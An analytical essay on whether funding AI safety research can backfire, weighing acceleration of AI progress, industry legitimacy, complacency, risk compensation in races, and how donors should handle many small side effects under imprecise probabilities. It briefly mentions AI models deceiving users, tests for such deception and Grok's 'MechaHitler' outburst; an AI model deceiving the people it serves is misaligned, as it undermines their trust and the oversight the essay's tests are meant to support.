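Christiano argued that we should expect safety research to contribute only a small part of AI progress, since it employs a small fraction of the people and they aren't trying to speed AI up. Bergal's $150 million is between 0.03% and 0.075% of Habryka's estimate of AI investment in 2023, and investment has grown a lot since. Even if companies had received the whole sum and progress were proportional to spending, a year of such funding would bring advanced AI forward by only 2.6 to 6.6 hours, which would raise the risk by 3 to 7.5 in a million. At the average risk reduction per dollar of safety spending, $150 million lowers the risk by 150 in a million, 20 to 50 times as much.

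This favors most safety grants if the average rate is roughly right. If safety spending achieves only a hundredth of what Greaves and MacAskill suppose, the benefit drops to 1.5 in a million and the acceleration outweighs it. A grant can be small relative to the AI industry and still do more harm than good, because its direct effect is small too.

The calculation also assumes that a dollar given to a safety group speeds up AI no more than any other dollar spent on AI, which the history contradicts. The disputed cases are a grant to a company that became a leader, a group of employees who founded another, and a training method that may have helped make chatbots popular. If the field has sped up AI by weeks, a few events like these probably account for most of the speedup. The size of a grant is a poor guide to whether it will lead to such an event. The donor would learn more by asking whether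 companies would pay for her group's methods to improve their products, and whether anyone in the group is likely to start a company.

Even then, rivals might have made the same advances. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for reasons that had nothing to do with safety. Christiano thinks that even without his own work, John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believes built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to a forceful argument against RLHF. If a competitor would have made the same advance six months later, safety researchers brought it forward by at most six months. The effect on advanced AI as a whole is usually much smaller, since other obstacles remain.

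Companies led by people who worry about catastrophe may also make catastrophe less likely. Open Philanthropy argued in 2017 that groups at the frontier would be essential for doing good safety research and shaping policy once advanced AI was near. If a careful company has a 10% chance of being the one whose choices decide the outcome, and its care would then cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, it lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, enough to offset six months of acceleration. The company's chance of being decisive and the effect of its care are both guesses, and the second assumes that the company stays careful when it has most to gain from hurrying.

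The value of delay is disputed. Christiano argued that holding back progress now leads to faster progress later, when companies discover what they have missed and spend heavily to catch up. He expected this to undo most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF. If it undoes four-fifths, a year's delay lowers risk by a net 0.2 percentage points, and the speed-up that would cancel a 1-in-1,000 reduction in risk rises from 37 days to about six months. One commenter objected that it would be better still if everyone then chose not to rush, but a single funder can't bring that about.

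Christiano also thought that most of the effective safety work would happen when systems were close to being dangerous. On that view, losing a week in 2018 did little harm because hardly anyone was using the time to reduce the risk. The harm is much greater shortly before dangerous systems arrive, when far more people are working on the problem and can study the systems that worry them. To be equally harmless, the donor's grant would have to speed up AI far less than the 2018 work did.

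## How safety work may lend legitimacy, breed complacency or sharpen competition

A safety group can raise the risk of catastrophe by making AI look safer, even if it trains no one for an AI company and invents nothing a company could sell. In response, legislators may relax, a company may release a system it would have held back, and a rival may decide it can safely move faster. These responses are harder to trace than hiring or investment because they depend on what people would have done if they had been more worried.

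### Who gains from a good reputation

*Industry legitimacy* is the acceptance AI companies gain from the public, governments and recruits, partly through their association with safety work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He acknowledges in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that when safety-minded people join a company, outsiders may read this as a stronger endorsement than it is and trust the company too much.

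His remedy was to publish his reservations. He thinks there is a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try with present knowledge. People who read this are unlikely to trust Anthropic too much, and one commenter thought the essay fully justified turning the job down. But more people will probably hear that a well-known writer on AI risk works at Anthropic than will read about his doubts.

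Taking such a job can also limit what a critic says later. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but can otherwise write freely, though he expects some informal pressure. He also criticises Anthropic for having used secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since dropped. Under such agreements, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee's silence means approval.

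Carlsmith still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, although he is less sure than he would like to be. A leading company can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and argue for regulation with unusual authority. He thinks this outweighs the company's contribution to racing, but he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these things when they would badly hurt its business. He adds that any comparison with a world without Anthropic should account for what its staff would be doing instead.

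A careful company's good reputation is also supposed to help reduce risk. In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argues that responsible companies find it easier to recruit, which pushes their competitors to become more responsible. (Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and his wife co-founded it, so he has a large financial stake in its success.) If he is right, the donor should count her group's partnership as a benefit when it helps a careful company hire people away from a careless one. If the partnership mainly reassures people about the industry as a whole, she should count it as a harm.

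Years of safety work don't seem to have reassured the American public much or earned the AI industry much goodwill. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a recent NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Opinion might have been even lower without the safety work, though, and the donor may have more reason to worry about legislators and recruits than about voters.

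### Voluntary policies and binding rules

A company that wants to avoid regulation can point to its safety team, its published policies and the outside groups that test its models. If legislators accept these as a substitute for law, safety work has helped to weaken regulation. This would matter less if companies reliably kept their policies even when doing so put them at a disadvantage to competitors.

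Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more dangerous. Carlsmith reports complaints that the company failed to define certain warning-sign tests by the time it trained models in a higher risk class. Critics also said that it weakened its protections against model theft so that they no longer covered employees with access to the model. Carlsmith had not looked into the details and thought Anthropic's choices might have been reasonable, but he took the episode as a sign of how little one can rely on voluntary policies, especially as competition intensifies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence that these work in the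 long term.

Voluntary policies can also shape later laws. Karnofsky says one of the main ways a leading company can reduce risk is to prototype rules that regulators could later impose. He sees no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which several of them were already doing voluntarily. This fits his account, but legislators might have written something stricter if they had not seen the companies' own frameworks.

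Purely technical research can affect regulation too. Schmied quotes Karnofsky's remark that policy will depend partly on how tractable alignment looks. Legislators may conclude that the companies have the problem under control if the donor's group reports that its methods catch deception reliably, but they may decide to act if it reports that a popular model deceives its users.

Even a very small effect of this kind could cancel the grant's benefit. With a 10% baseline risk, the donor's $1 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one in a million at the average rate for safety spending. If strict rules would lower that probability from 10% to 8%, the grant has no net effect on the risk if it reduces the chance of those rules passing by 1 in 20,000, and does twice as much good as she intended if it raises that chance by the same amount. No poll or study of legislators could detect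 a change that small. The examples of Anthropic's policy and the California law suggest that safety work can either help or hinder such rules, but she can't tell from them which her grant would do, or by how much.

### Problems that leaders can see

People inside a company can also become too confident. In an excerpt in *Quotes*, Karnofsky imagines alignment research that works well but leads people to think the problem is closer to solved than it is, so they move on to other things. He also imagines people abandoning an approach that would have worked because they are excited about a different method, which then fails. Schmied also takes the danger of a false sense of security seriously. Neither estimates how often this happens.

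The first section raised the worry that solving a problem leaders can see may lead them to deploy sooner and leave less time for hidden problems. That worry comes from Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), which calls the visible problems *legible* and the hidden ones *illegible*. The paper concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that the most important task is to make illegible problems legible. Wei Dai says he thought of the worry while trying to work out why Carlsmith's move to Anthropic bothered him.

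How much this matters depends on what leaders would do if the legible problem stayed open. Suppose that releasing a system with the problem unsolved would add five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that h is the probability that leaders would release it anyway. If they would instead wait, solving the problem brings the release forward by a year and adds one point, because researchers have less time to find the hidden problems. The expected reduction in risk, in percentage points, is

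5h − (1 − h) = 6h − 1.

With these invented numbers, solving the problem is worthwhile if h is above one in six. If leaders would certainly wait, solving it does only harm.

A commenter on Dai's post doubted that leaders would wait. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter said that people with the right incentives can be amazingly good at not noticing obvious problems. These anecdotes concern failures much less serious than a catastrophe, and leaders might be more careful with a system they thought could kill them. Still, h would have to be quite low for Dai's conclusion to hold in the example, and the little evidence available suggests it isn't.

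In these terms, Christiano's defence of human feedback is that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem before they can make progress on a hidden one. Dai replies that there may be still less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Someone else objected that the form of Dai's argument is suspicious, because it tells people not to make a straightforward improvement in case others respond badly. The exchange that followed showed that people who build more capable AI could defend their work in the same way, by saying that everyone wants AI to be both capable and safe in the end and leaving others to make it safe.

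Dai's argument is fairly favorable to the donor's group, because a working test for deception would make a hidden problem visible, which he thinks is almost as good as solving it. But a commenter on his post points out that further work can then do more harm than good. Once leaders can see the deception and refuse to release the system, a second grant to remove the deception might mainly bring the release forward. The donor would therefore have to judge that grant separately, even if the first one succeeded.

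### The climber and the chalk

A more general argument that protection can do harm comes from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*. A rock climber is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. You are certain that she will fall at some point. If she falls now, she may break a few bones, but chalk will help her reach a height from which a fall would kill her. You should therefore refuse to give it to her. Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

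1. We are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect things to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

They don't mean this to cover every kind of safety. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous in future, so the second and third premises don't apply to it.

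The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose a climber is certain to fall without chalk, and that fall does one unit of harm, while a fall with chalk would do three. If she is also certain to fall with chalk, the chalk triples the expected harm. But if the chalk gives her an 80% chance of reaching the top, the expected harm drops to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so she should have it.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to think that AI will fail eventually. Safety depends on fallible people, such as regulators and programmers. Near-perfect safety also takes much finer control than damage does, just as the centre of a dartboard is harder to hit than the board. And even if safety and danger grow at the same average rate, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to expect a serious accident at some point. But they define failure as an event directly responsible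 for at least 10,000 deaths, far less than the catastrophe the donor fears, and they call it implausible to be completely sure that AI will cause an Armageddon.

If the certain failure is only a serious accident, what happens afterwards matters. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first explosion will then be larger. They argue that AI is different because an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one. That is plausible, but when an opponent suggests that we might learn from failures, they reply that human institutions may adapt too slowly to keep up with AI. If institutions do adapt that slowly, an early accident would be much less useful, because people would soon carry on as before.

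They also concede that some protection is more like a handle fixed to the cliff, which helps the climber get higher but also gives her something to grab if she slips. It may be worth having even though she would fall from further up. The donor's test works like a handle if the company would withdraw a system that failed it, because the test could then prevent a disaster at any level of capability. If the company would advertise a pass and ignore a fail, the test is like chalk and only helps the company build more capable systems.

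### Cheaper safety in a race

Economists and psychologists call the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer *risk compensation*. It usually reduces the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it, as with seatbelts. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that in a race, risk compensation can eliminate the benefit or even increase the overall risk. The paper models two countries competing to deploy a risky military technology, but companies could face the same trade-off between safety and performance.

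In each round, the players can use a powerful version of the technology, use a weaker one that they understand better, or wait. An attempt with either version may win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. The powerful version seldom fails harmlessly but is more likely to cause a disaster. A player who uses the more powerful version tries first, and if both use the same one, chance decides the order. After each round, either player may master the technology completely, and the race then ends safely. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both players −1, where e is less than 1.

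Suppose the players are equally advanced and both use the same version. Let δ be the probability that one attempt causes a disaster, σ the probability that it fails harmlessly, and α the probability that a given player masters the technology after a round. The second player gets a turn only if the first fails, so the chance of disaster in a round is δ + σδ. The race continues in the same state only if both attempts fail and neither player masters the technology. It follows that the total probability of disaster is

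R = δ(1 + σ) / (1 − σ²(1 − α)²).

In Stafford and colleagues' example, the weaker version causes a disaster 5% of the time and fails harmlessly 50% of the time. The powerful version fails harmlessly 5% of the time, α is 25% and e is 0.3. If both players use the weaker version, R is 8.7% and each player's expected payoff is −0.224.

One attempt with the powerful version has probability δ₀ of causing a disaster. A player who switches to it while the other holds back has an expected payoff of −(δ₀ + 0.014), because that player goes first and is nearly always the one to end the race. Switching gives a better expected payoff than holding back if δ₀ is below about 21%. The other player then does better by switching too.

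| δ₀ | Version both players use | Total probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Weaker | 8.7% |
| 20% | Powerful | 21.0% |
| 15% | Powerful | 15.8% |
| 10% | Powerful | 10.5% |
| 8.3% | Powerful | 8.7% |
| 6% | Powerful | 6.3% |

If safety researchers reduce δ₀ from 22% to 20%, they make the powerful version safer but raise the total risk by 12 percentage points. The total risk rises because the players stop holding back once δ₀ falls below 21%, but the powerful version isn't as safe over the whole race as the weaker one was until δ₀ falls to 8.3%. Stafford and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind exists when the weaker version is safe enough and its rate of harmless failure lies in a middle range.

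The reversal also requires that the players were already holding back. If losing is twice as bad (e = 0.6), they use the powerful version whenever δ₀ is below about 34%, so cutting δ₀ from 22% to 20% reduces the total risk from 23.1% to 21.0%. Even with e = 0.3 and δ₀ at 22%, each player would use the powerful version if it expected the other to do so, but Stafford and colleagues assume that the players settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that neither wants to abandon.

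The jump from 8.7% to 21% is so large partly because the players can choose between only two versions. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and several colleagues, in which developers choose from a continuous range of versions. They trade some or all of a safety improvement for better performance, so the safety benefit shrinks and may disappear. Total risk rises only under quite restrictive assumptions, which Modeling Cooperation considers "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

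Later theoretical work reaches different conclusions about the effect of competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a race can continue indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but cannot occur if the risk is high. This supports the worry that safer technology encourages racing. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers companies that build products on someone else's AI model and bear some of the losses when it fails. These companies will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. That reasoning works best for failures that customers notice and lose money on, whereas a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not customers.

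*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to what their opponent had just done. This supports another of Stafford and colleagues' findings, that a capable competitor who is slightly behind can be more dangerous than one who has caught up. The experiment provides evidence about the direction of competitive pressure among volunteers in a game, but not about the size of the effect on real companies. The result concerns players' positions in the race, so it doesn't establish how developers would respond to safer technology.

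Karnofsky offers a different reason to doubt the reversal. He says many of the people in the AI race don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them, so they wouldn't slow down if other companies did, and they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. These developers already use the most powerful AI they can build, so they have no restraint for safety research to weaken, and making that AI safer simply reduces the risk. They also wouldn't wait for anyone to solve Dai's legible problems. Karnofsky has an obvious interest in defending a company that competes at the frontier, but the Pentagon's contract with xAI fits his description better than it fits the idea that leaders are waiting for safety research to catch up.

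Schmied's post *A brief list* leaves out the old worry that safety work slows down only the careful companies, because Anthropic has since taken the lead. If he is right, it may seem best to help the careful developers win, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make a race safer unless they are much more careful than their competitors. To judge that, a donor would need to know how a company behaves under pressure, and its published policies are a weak guide to that behaviour.

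Stafford and colleagues suggest two precautions for researchers who think developers do hold back. One is to delay sharing a safety improvement until it is large enough to reduce the total risk, which in the example means getting δ₀ below 8.3%. The other is to make a less powerful version of the technology safer. If δ₀ is 20%, both players use the powerful version and the total risk is 21%. Reducing the weaker version's chance of disaster from 5% to 3% makes holding back worthwhile again, and the total risk falls to 5.2%.

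## Whether many small side effects cancel out

A donor can ask former trainees where they work now, and she can ask a company what it would do if a model failed her group's test. But most side effects of a grant are too small and too numerous to study in this way. A workshop makes forty people miss other appointments, a paper gives a student at another university an idea for her thesis, and a new job leads somebody to move to a different city. People who think the direct effect should decide often say that such effects "cancel out". They may mean any of three things:

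- *Cancelling in fact*: the good and bad effects will really add up to almost nothing.
- *Cancelling in expectation*: the effects may add up to something large, but the donor's best estimate of the sum is zero.
- *Being safe to ignore*: the donor will make the same choice if she leaves the effects out.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The sum of the side effects can be enormous even if the best estimate of it was zero. The donor can safely ignore an effect that doesn't cancel if it is tiny compared with the direct effect, or if it will happen whether or not she makes the grant. She may also have reason to think about effects that cancel in expectation, because learning whether a large sum will be positive or negative could change her mind.

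### Why small effects don't cancel in fact

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared the remote consequences of an act to ripples on a pond, which fade as they spread. Greaves disagrees, because the number of people who exist only because of a few seconds' delay probably grows with each generation.

She also denies that large remote effects balance one another, whereas Cowen relied on such balancing, at least for big actions. Her argument uses a *random walk*. If you toss a coin 100 times, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, you finish on average about 8 steps from where you began. After 10,000 tosses, the average distance is about 80 steps, and the chance of finishing exactly where you began is below 1%. The distance has fallen from 8% to 0.8% of the steps taken, which may be why people expect everything to even out, but it has grown tenfold in absolute terms, in proportion to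 the square root of the number of steps.

If many of the individual side effects of helping an old lady cross the road matter more than her safe crossing, their sum almost certainly does too. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out better than walking past.

A random walk also shows why a small push can still be worth making, since random noise doesn't reduce the push's expected benefit. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines that a society's moral values improve or worsen at random, one step at a time. Moving the society from +2 to +3 raises its expected position by one step at every later date, although the later steps soon make it impossible to see what difference the push made.

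But the example assumes that the push leaves later steps as likely to be good as bad. A grant that makes AI companies hurry slightly might make bad steps more likely. Tarsney sets such worries aside, assuming that supporters and critics of work on the far future mainly disagree about whether anyone can predictably improve it, not about harmful side effects.

### The argument from indifference

Greaves argues that side effects cancel in expectation because the paired stories about the old lady are equally probable, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping her and walking past. The helper needs to estimate only this difference, not the total value of everything that would follow from either act.

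Lenman had objected that this reasoning needs a *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally probable when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle gives different probabilities depending on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that its cover has a single colour. The probability that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours including red.

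Greaves replies that the example refutes only an unrestricted principle. We rely on indifference when we assign a 50% chance of heads to a coin we know nothing about. Medical researchers rely on it when they start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possible results alike before any data come in. A person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about a test result. Greaves admits that nobody has worked out exactly which restricted principle is correct, but she thinks one clearly applies to the case of the old lady.

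Friederich thinks exact equality is too strict a requirement even there, because helping the old lady makes the helper more likely to befriend her or fall in love with her son. He thinks it is enough that the helper has no reason to expect the unforeseen consequences of either act to be systematically better. He also describes a traveller at an unmarked fork in the road. Her choice will determine whether she catches her boat, but she has no reason to prefer either road. A large, direct effect can therefore also cancel in expectation if the evidence is perfectly symmetrical, which it would no longer be if one road had fresh wheel tracks.

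The missed appointments probably pass this test, but the trainee who may leave to build more capable AI doesn't. The arguments about her may be inconclusive. However, Greaves points out that no plausible principle requires us to give a claim and its denial equal probabilities whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, tries to do without a principle of indifference by arguing that consequences we know nothing about give us no reason for or against an act. Lenman thought that saving one life must be a very weak reason to act, a "drop in the ocean" beside the vast consequences we can't see. Chappell answers that the strength of the reason depends on the size of the drop, not the ocean. That seems right about expected value, since an expected benefit of 80 lives is still 80 lives after we add any number of effects whose expected value is zero.

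Chappell extends this reply to cases where we have systematic reasons on both sides, such as the effect of bednets on population. He thinks we should keep our initial estimate until a sceptic shows us a better one. He adds that a small donor who has little chance of resolving the uncertainty can often ignore it, but a funder who directs billions has more reason to investigate.

The reply works better for saving a child than for the safety grant. The estimate of one life saved rests on evidence about malaria, which speculation about the year 3000 does not weaken. The safety donor's estimate of the direct effect is itself a guess about how her money will change a future event, and it is no better supported than her guesses about the trainees. Leaving the trainees out therefore needs at least as much justification as including them.

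### Adding up ten thousand effects

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a $10 million programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, the average rate for safety spending on the earlier assumption of a 10% risk. The programme also has 10,000 small side effects, each of which typically moves the same probability up or down by 1 in 10 million.

Write n for the number of side effects and σ for the *spread* (standard deviation) of each, which measures how far it typically falls from its average. If the effects are independent, their variances (the squares of their spreads) add up to nσ². The spread of the sum is then

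σ√n = 10⁻⁷ × 100 = 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 100,000, as large as the direct effect.

Effects that share a cause tend to go the same way. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the sum is

nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any pair of effects, but across nearly 50 million pairs it multiplies the variance of the sum by about 101. The standard deviation of the sum is therefore about ten times what it would be if the effects were uncorrelated.

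So far each effect has had an average of zero. If the average is μ instead, the expected sum is nμ. Let μ be one hundredth of σ, in the harmful direction. Then

nμ = 10,000 × −10⁻⁹ = −10⁻⁵,

which cancels the direct effect completely.

The table gives the results in units of 1 in 100,000. The last column assumes that the sum follows a bell curve.

| Side effects | Expected sum | Spread of the sum | Expected total, with the direct effect | Chance that the programme lowers the risk |
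|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no bias | 0 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Correlation of 0.01, no bias | 0 | 10 | 1 | 54% |
| Independent, harmful bias of σ/100 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Independent, harmful bias of σ/50 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 16% |

Correlation does not change the expected total, which is always the sum of the individual effects' expected values. In the second row, the programme is only slightly more likely to help than to do harm, but its expected value is the same as in the first row.

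The larger spread does make research more valuable. If a funder could learn the true total in advance and pay for the programme only if it was good, the expected benefit would rise by about 8% in the first row and about 350% in the second.

Bias is the main threat to the programme. If all 10,000 effects were the same size, a bias of σ/100 would mean that 5,050 were harmful and 4,950 helpful. Researchers could not detect such a small imbalance from any realistic record. They would have to measure about 40,000 effects, all the side effects of four such programmes, to distinguish the bias from chance by even two standard errors.

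The same arithmetic applies to insurance. If a company insures 10,000 houses in one town, total burglary losses are fairly predictable, but a single flood can damage all the houses at once. If every premium is slightly too low, selling more policies increases the expected loss. Expanding a safety programme doesn't protect against bias either. If doubling its size doubles both the direct effect and the number of side effects, a bias that cancelled the benefit before would still cancel it.

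The result also depends on the size of the small effects. If σ were a hundred times smaller, the 10,000 effects could cancel the direct effect only if practically all of them were harmful. Nobody has measured σ or n for a safety grant, so the example can't show that small side effects outweigh the direct effect. But it does show that the donor can't dismiss them just because each is a hundredth the size of the benefit.

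### What the side effects have in common

Many small side effects of safety work affect risk by changing the pace of AI progress. A student who attends a workshop learns to train models, a free software tool saves engineers an afternoon, and a newspaper article about the dangers persuades an investor that AI is worth investing in. On the earlier assumption about delay, a speed-up of nine hours would cancel a benefit of 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand side effects would add up to nine hours if each sped up progress by an average of about three seconds.

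The donor's beliefs about speed determine whether this shared cause produces bias or correlation. If she is confident that faster progress is more dangerous, and safety work speeds AI up more often than it slows it down, the side effects are biased against her programme. If she can't tell whether faster progress is good or bad, the side effects may have an expected value of zero, but they are correlated, because nearly all of them will turn out harmful or nearly all will turn out helpful. Greaves and Tarsney point out that faster growth might shorten a dangerous period in history, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

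Trust in AI companies is another shared cause. Every joint paper, advisory role and friendly press release may add a little to it, and if that trust weakens regulation, the small harms add up.

Shared causes can also work in the programme's favour, since its workshops, papers and casual conversations may all make people in AI slightly more careful. An average bias of σ/100 in the helpful direction would double the programme's expected benefit. There is no general reason to expect the harmful bias to be larger, and no reason to expect the two to match.

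The donor's errors in judging the effects may be related even if the effects are not. If she likes the group and judges each of its effects slightly too favorably, her errors will add up instead of averaging out, however many effects she considers.

### Does one discovery upset the balance?

Defenders of cancelling in expectation can accept all this for effects we know something about. They argue that if we have no idea what the remaining effects are, our best estimate of their sum should still be zero. DiGiovanni quotes two versions of this view. MacAskill says that when our actions change who is born, "the chance of harm cancels out" against the chance of doing more good than expected. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares says that if he has no idea what surprises are coming, and no reason to think they will make an event more or less likely, he keeps his estimate but expects it to move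 more in future, which in the table's terms means a larger spread around the same average.

DiGiovanni objects that we can't keep assuming unknown considerations cancel out after we discover a new one, because the discovery should also change what we believe about those we haven't discovered.

How much finding one harmful effect should change the donor's estimate depends on how correlated the effects are. If they are independent, the donor lowers the estimate by the size of that effect and learns nothing about the other 9,999. MacAskill's example is close to this. If we learned that one delayed bus led to the birth of a tyrant, we would know no more about what other delayed buses will do.

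The correlated case is very different. Let every effect have the same size, and let it be equally likely that 55% of them are harmful or that 55% are helpful. This produces a correlation of 0.01. After the donor finds one harmful effect, the probability that most are harmful rises from 50% to 55%. Each effect she hasn't found then has an expected value of

(0.55 × −0.1σ) + (0.45 × 0.1σ) = −0.01σ,

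which is the bias that wiped out the programme's benefit in the table. A discovery only a hundredth as large as the direct effect has cancelled it, almost entirely through what it implies about the rest.

So DiGiovanni is right that a discovery can break the balance, but that doesn't mean it was a mistake to assume balance before the discovery. The donor was equally likely to find a helpful effect first, which would have doubled the expected benefit instead of reducing it to zero. The average of those two outcomes is the benefit she started with. If the possibility of learning something later made today's estimate wrong, we couldn't give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads before tossing it.

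But the donor has already heard many arguments about safety work, and they are evidence about the ones she hasn't heard. Suppose she has found 12 harmful effects and 10 helpful ones. If she was equally likely to notice either kind, the expected sum of the remaining effects is about −2 in 100,000, twice the direct effect and in the opposite direction. She could then easily follow Robi Rahman's advice to correct the estimate and act on the result.

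As DiGiovanni warns, she may not have been equally likely to notice both kinds. If harms are twice as easy to notice, perhaps because they make better stories, then equal numbers of harmful and helpful effects should have given her about two harms for every benefit. In that case, 12 to 10 is surprisingly good news, and the expected sum of the remaining effects becomes about +5 in 100,000. If benefits are easier to notice, because grant applicants write them down, the same list is worse news than it first appeared.

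This is a strong reason not to set the unknown effects to zero just because they are unknown. Zero would be the right estimate if the donor's evidence about her search were as symmetrical as the traveller's evidence about the two roads, but she knows who applied for the money, who criticised it and what each had to gain. She could still assign probabilities to different explanations of why she found what she did and reach a single estimate, which would probably not be exactly zero. DiGiovanni thinks any such probabilities would be arbitrary. The disagreement is then about whether she should settle on one set of probabilities, and arguments about symmetry can't resolve it.

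The donor can therefore leave out the missed appointments and chance meetings, however many there are and however much they change the world, but she can't dismiss effects on the pace of AI or trust in AI companies just because they are small and numerous. She doesn't need to list these effects, but she needs evidence about their average to show that the direct effect outweighs them. For the pace of AI, the earlier comparison between safety spending and the whole AI industry gives one such estimate. It put the benefit at 20 to 50 times the harm, so a bias in these effects could reverse the result only if a safety dollar sped up AI 20 to 50 times as much as any other dollar spent on AI, or if the direct effect was much smaller than she thought.

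## Whether a large direct effect settles the choice when probabilities are imprecise

A donor who can't decide why her list contains more harms than benefits can keep a probability function for each explanation, meaning a complete assignment of probabilities to the possibilities she recognises. Together these functions make up her representor, and the direct effect, d, and the sum of the side effects, S, each become a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that such models have a long history. They make it harder for a large direct effect to settle the choice, because the donor has to check it against every function she has kept.

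### Why keep more than one function?

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is one third, but the probability of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Daniel Ellsberg described this problem in 1961 and noticed that people who prefer a bet on red to one on black may also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because red would have to be more probable than black for the first and less probable for the second. These people seem to care about how much they know about the probabilities as well as what they expect.

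Mogensen thinks our evidence about the remote effects of charity resembles our evidence about the black balls. It is incomplete and points in several directions, so a single precise figure would hide how little we know. We then need a way to choose when the probability functions disagree. Under DiGiovanni's rule, known as the *maximality rule*, one act is better than another if and only if it has the higher expected value on every function. If the two values are equal on every function, the acts are equally good. In all other cases neither is better, and either is permissible when they are the only options.

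The rule's main attraction is that it never makes the donor prefer an act that is worse on a probability function she takes seriously. Mogensen claims only that nobody has found a clearly better rule, not that this one is correct.

### What the direct effect has to overcome

For each function P, the difference in value between making a grant and not making it is

(d(P) + S(P)) × V(P),

if we ignore everything unrelated to the catastrophe. The functions may disagree enormously about V, since some may give humanity a million years on Earth and others a galaxy. But V is positive on all of them. The grant is therefore better than nothing if and only if

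d(P) + S(P) > 0 for every P.

Suppose a foundation is considering a $1 billion safety programme. We can measure its effects in units of 1 in 100,000, which Greaves and MacAskill suggest as a lower bound on the chance that $1 billion, carefully spent, would avert an AI catastrophe. The table uses invented figures to show four sets of beliefs that a careful person might hold about the programme.

| Beliefs | d | S | d + S | Better than nothing? |
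|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: any d can go with any S | 1 to 4 | −3 to 3 | −2 to 7 | Not settled |
| Narrow: any d can go with any S | 1 to 4 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | Yes |
| Proportional: S is always −0.5d | 1 to 4 | −2 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | Yes |
| Reversed: S is always 0.5d − 2.5 | 1 to 4 | −2 to −0.5 | −1 to 3.5 | Not settled |

The direct effect is the same in every row. With the wide beliefs, it is positive on every probability function, and its highest value exceeds any possible harm. The programme still isn't better than doing nothing, because on one function the direct effect (d) is 1 and the side effects (S) are −3. With the narrow beliefs, the programme is better than doing nothing, because even the smallest direct effect is twice as large as the worst side effect.

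Someone might hold the proportional beliefs because she thinks AI companies always use up half of any gain in safety by releasing systems sooner. If she wrote down the ranges for d and S separately, she would add the lowest d to the lowest S, get −1, and conclude that the programme might do harm. But none of her functions combines those two figures, because when d is 1, S is only −0.5.

The reversed beliefs have the same separate ranges but lead to a different verdict. They might belong to someone who thinks weak safety methods do the most damage, because companies trust them and grow complacent. On her functions, a direct effect of 1 comes with a side effect of −2. So a spreadsheet that lists the ranges of d and S separately leaves out which values go together, and the verdict depends on that. For each side effect, the foundation should ask whether it would be larger or smaller if the programme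 achieved little.

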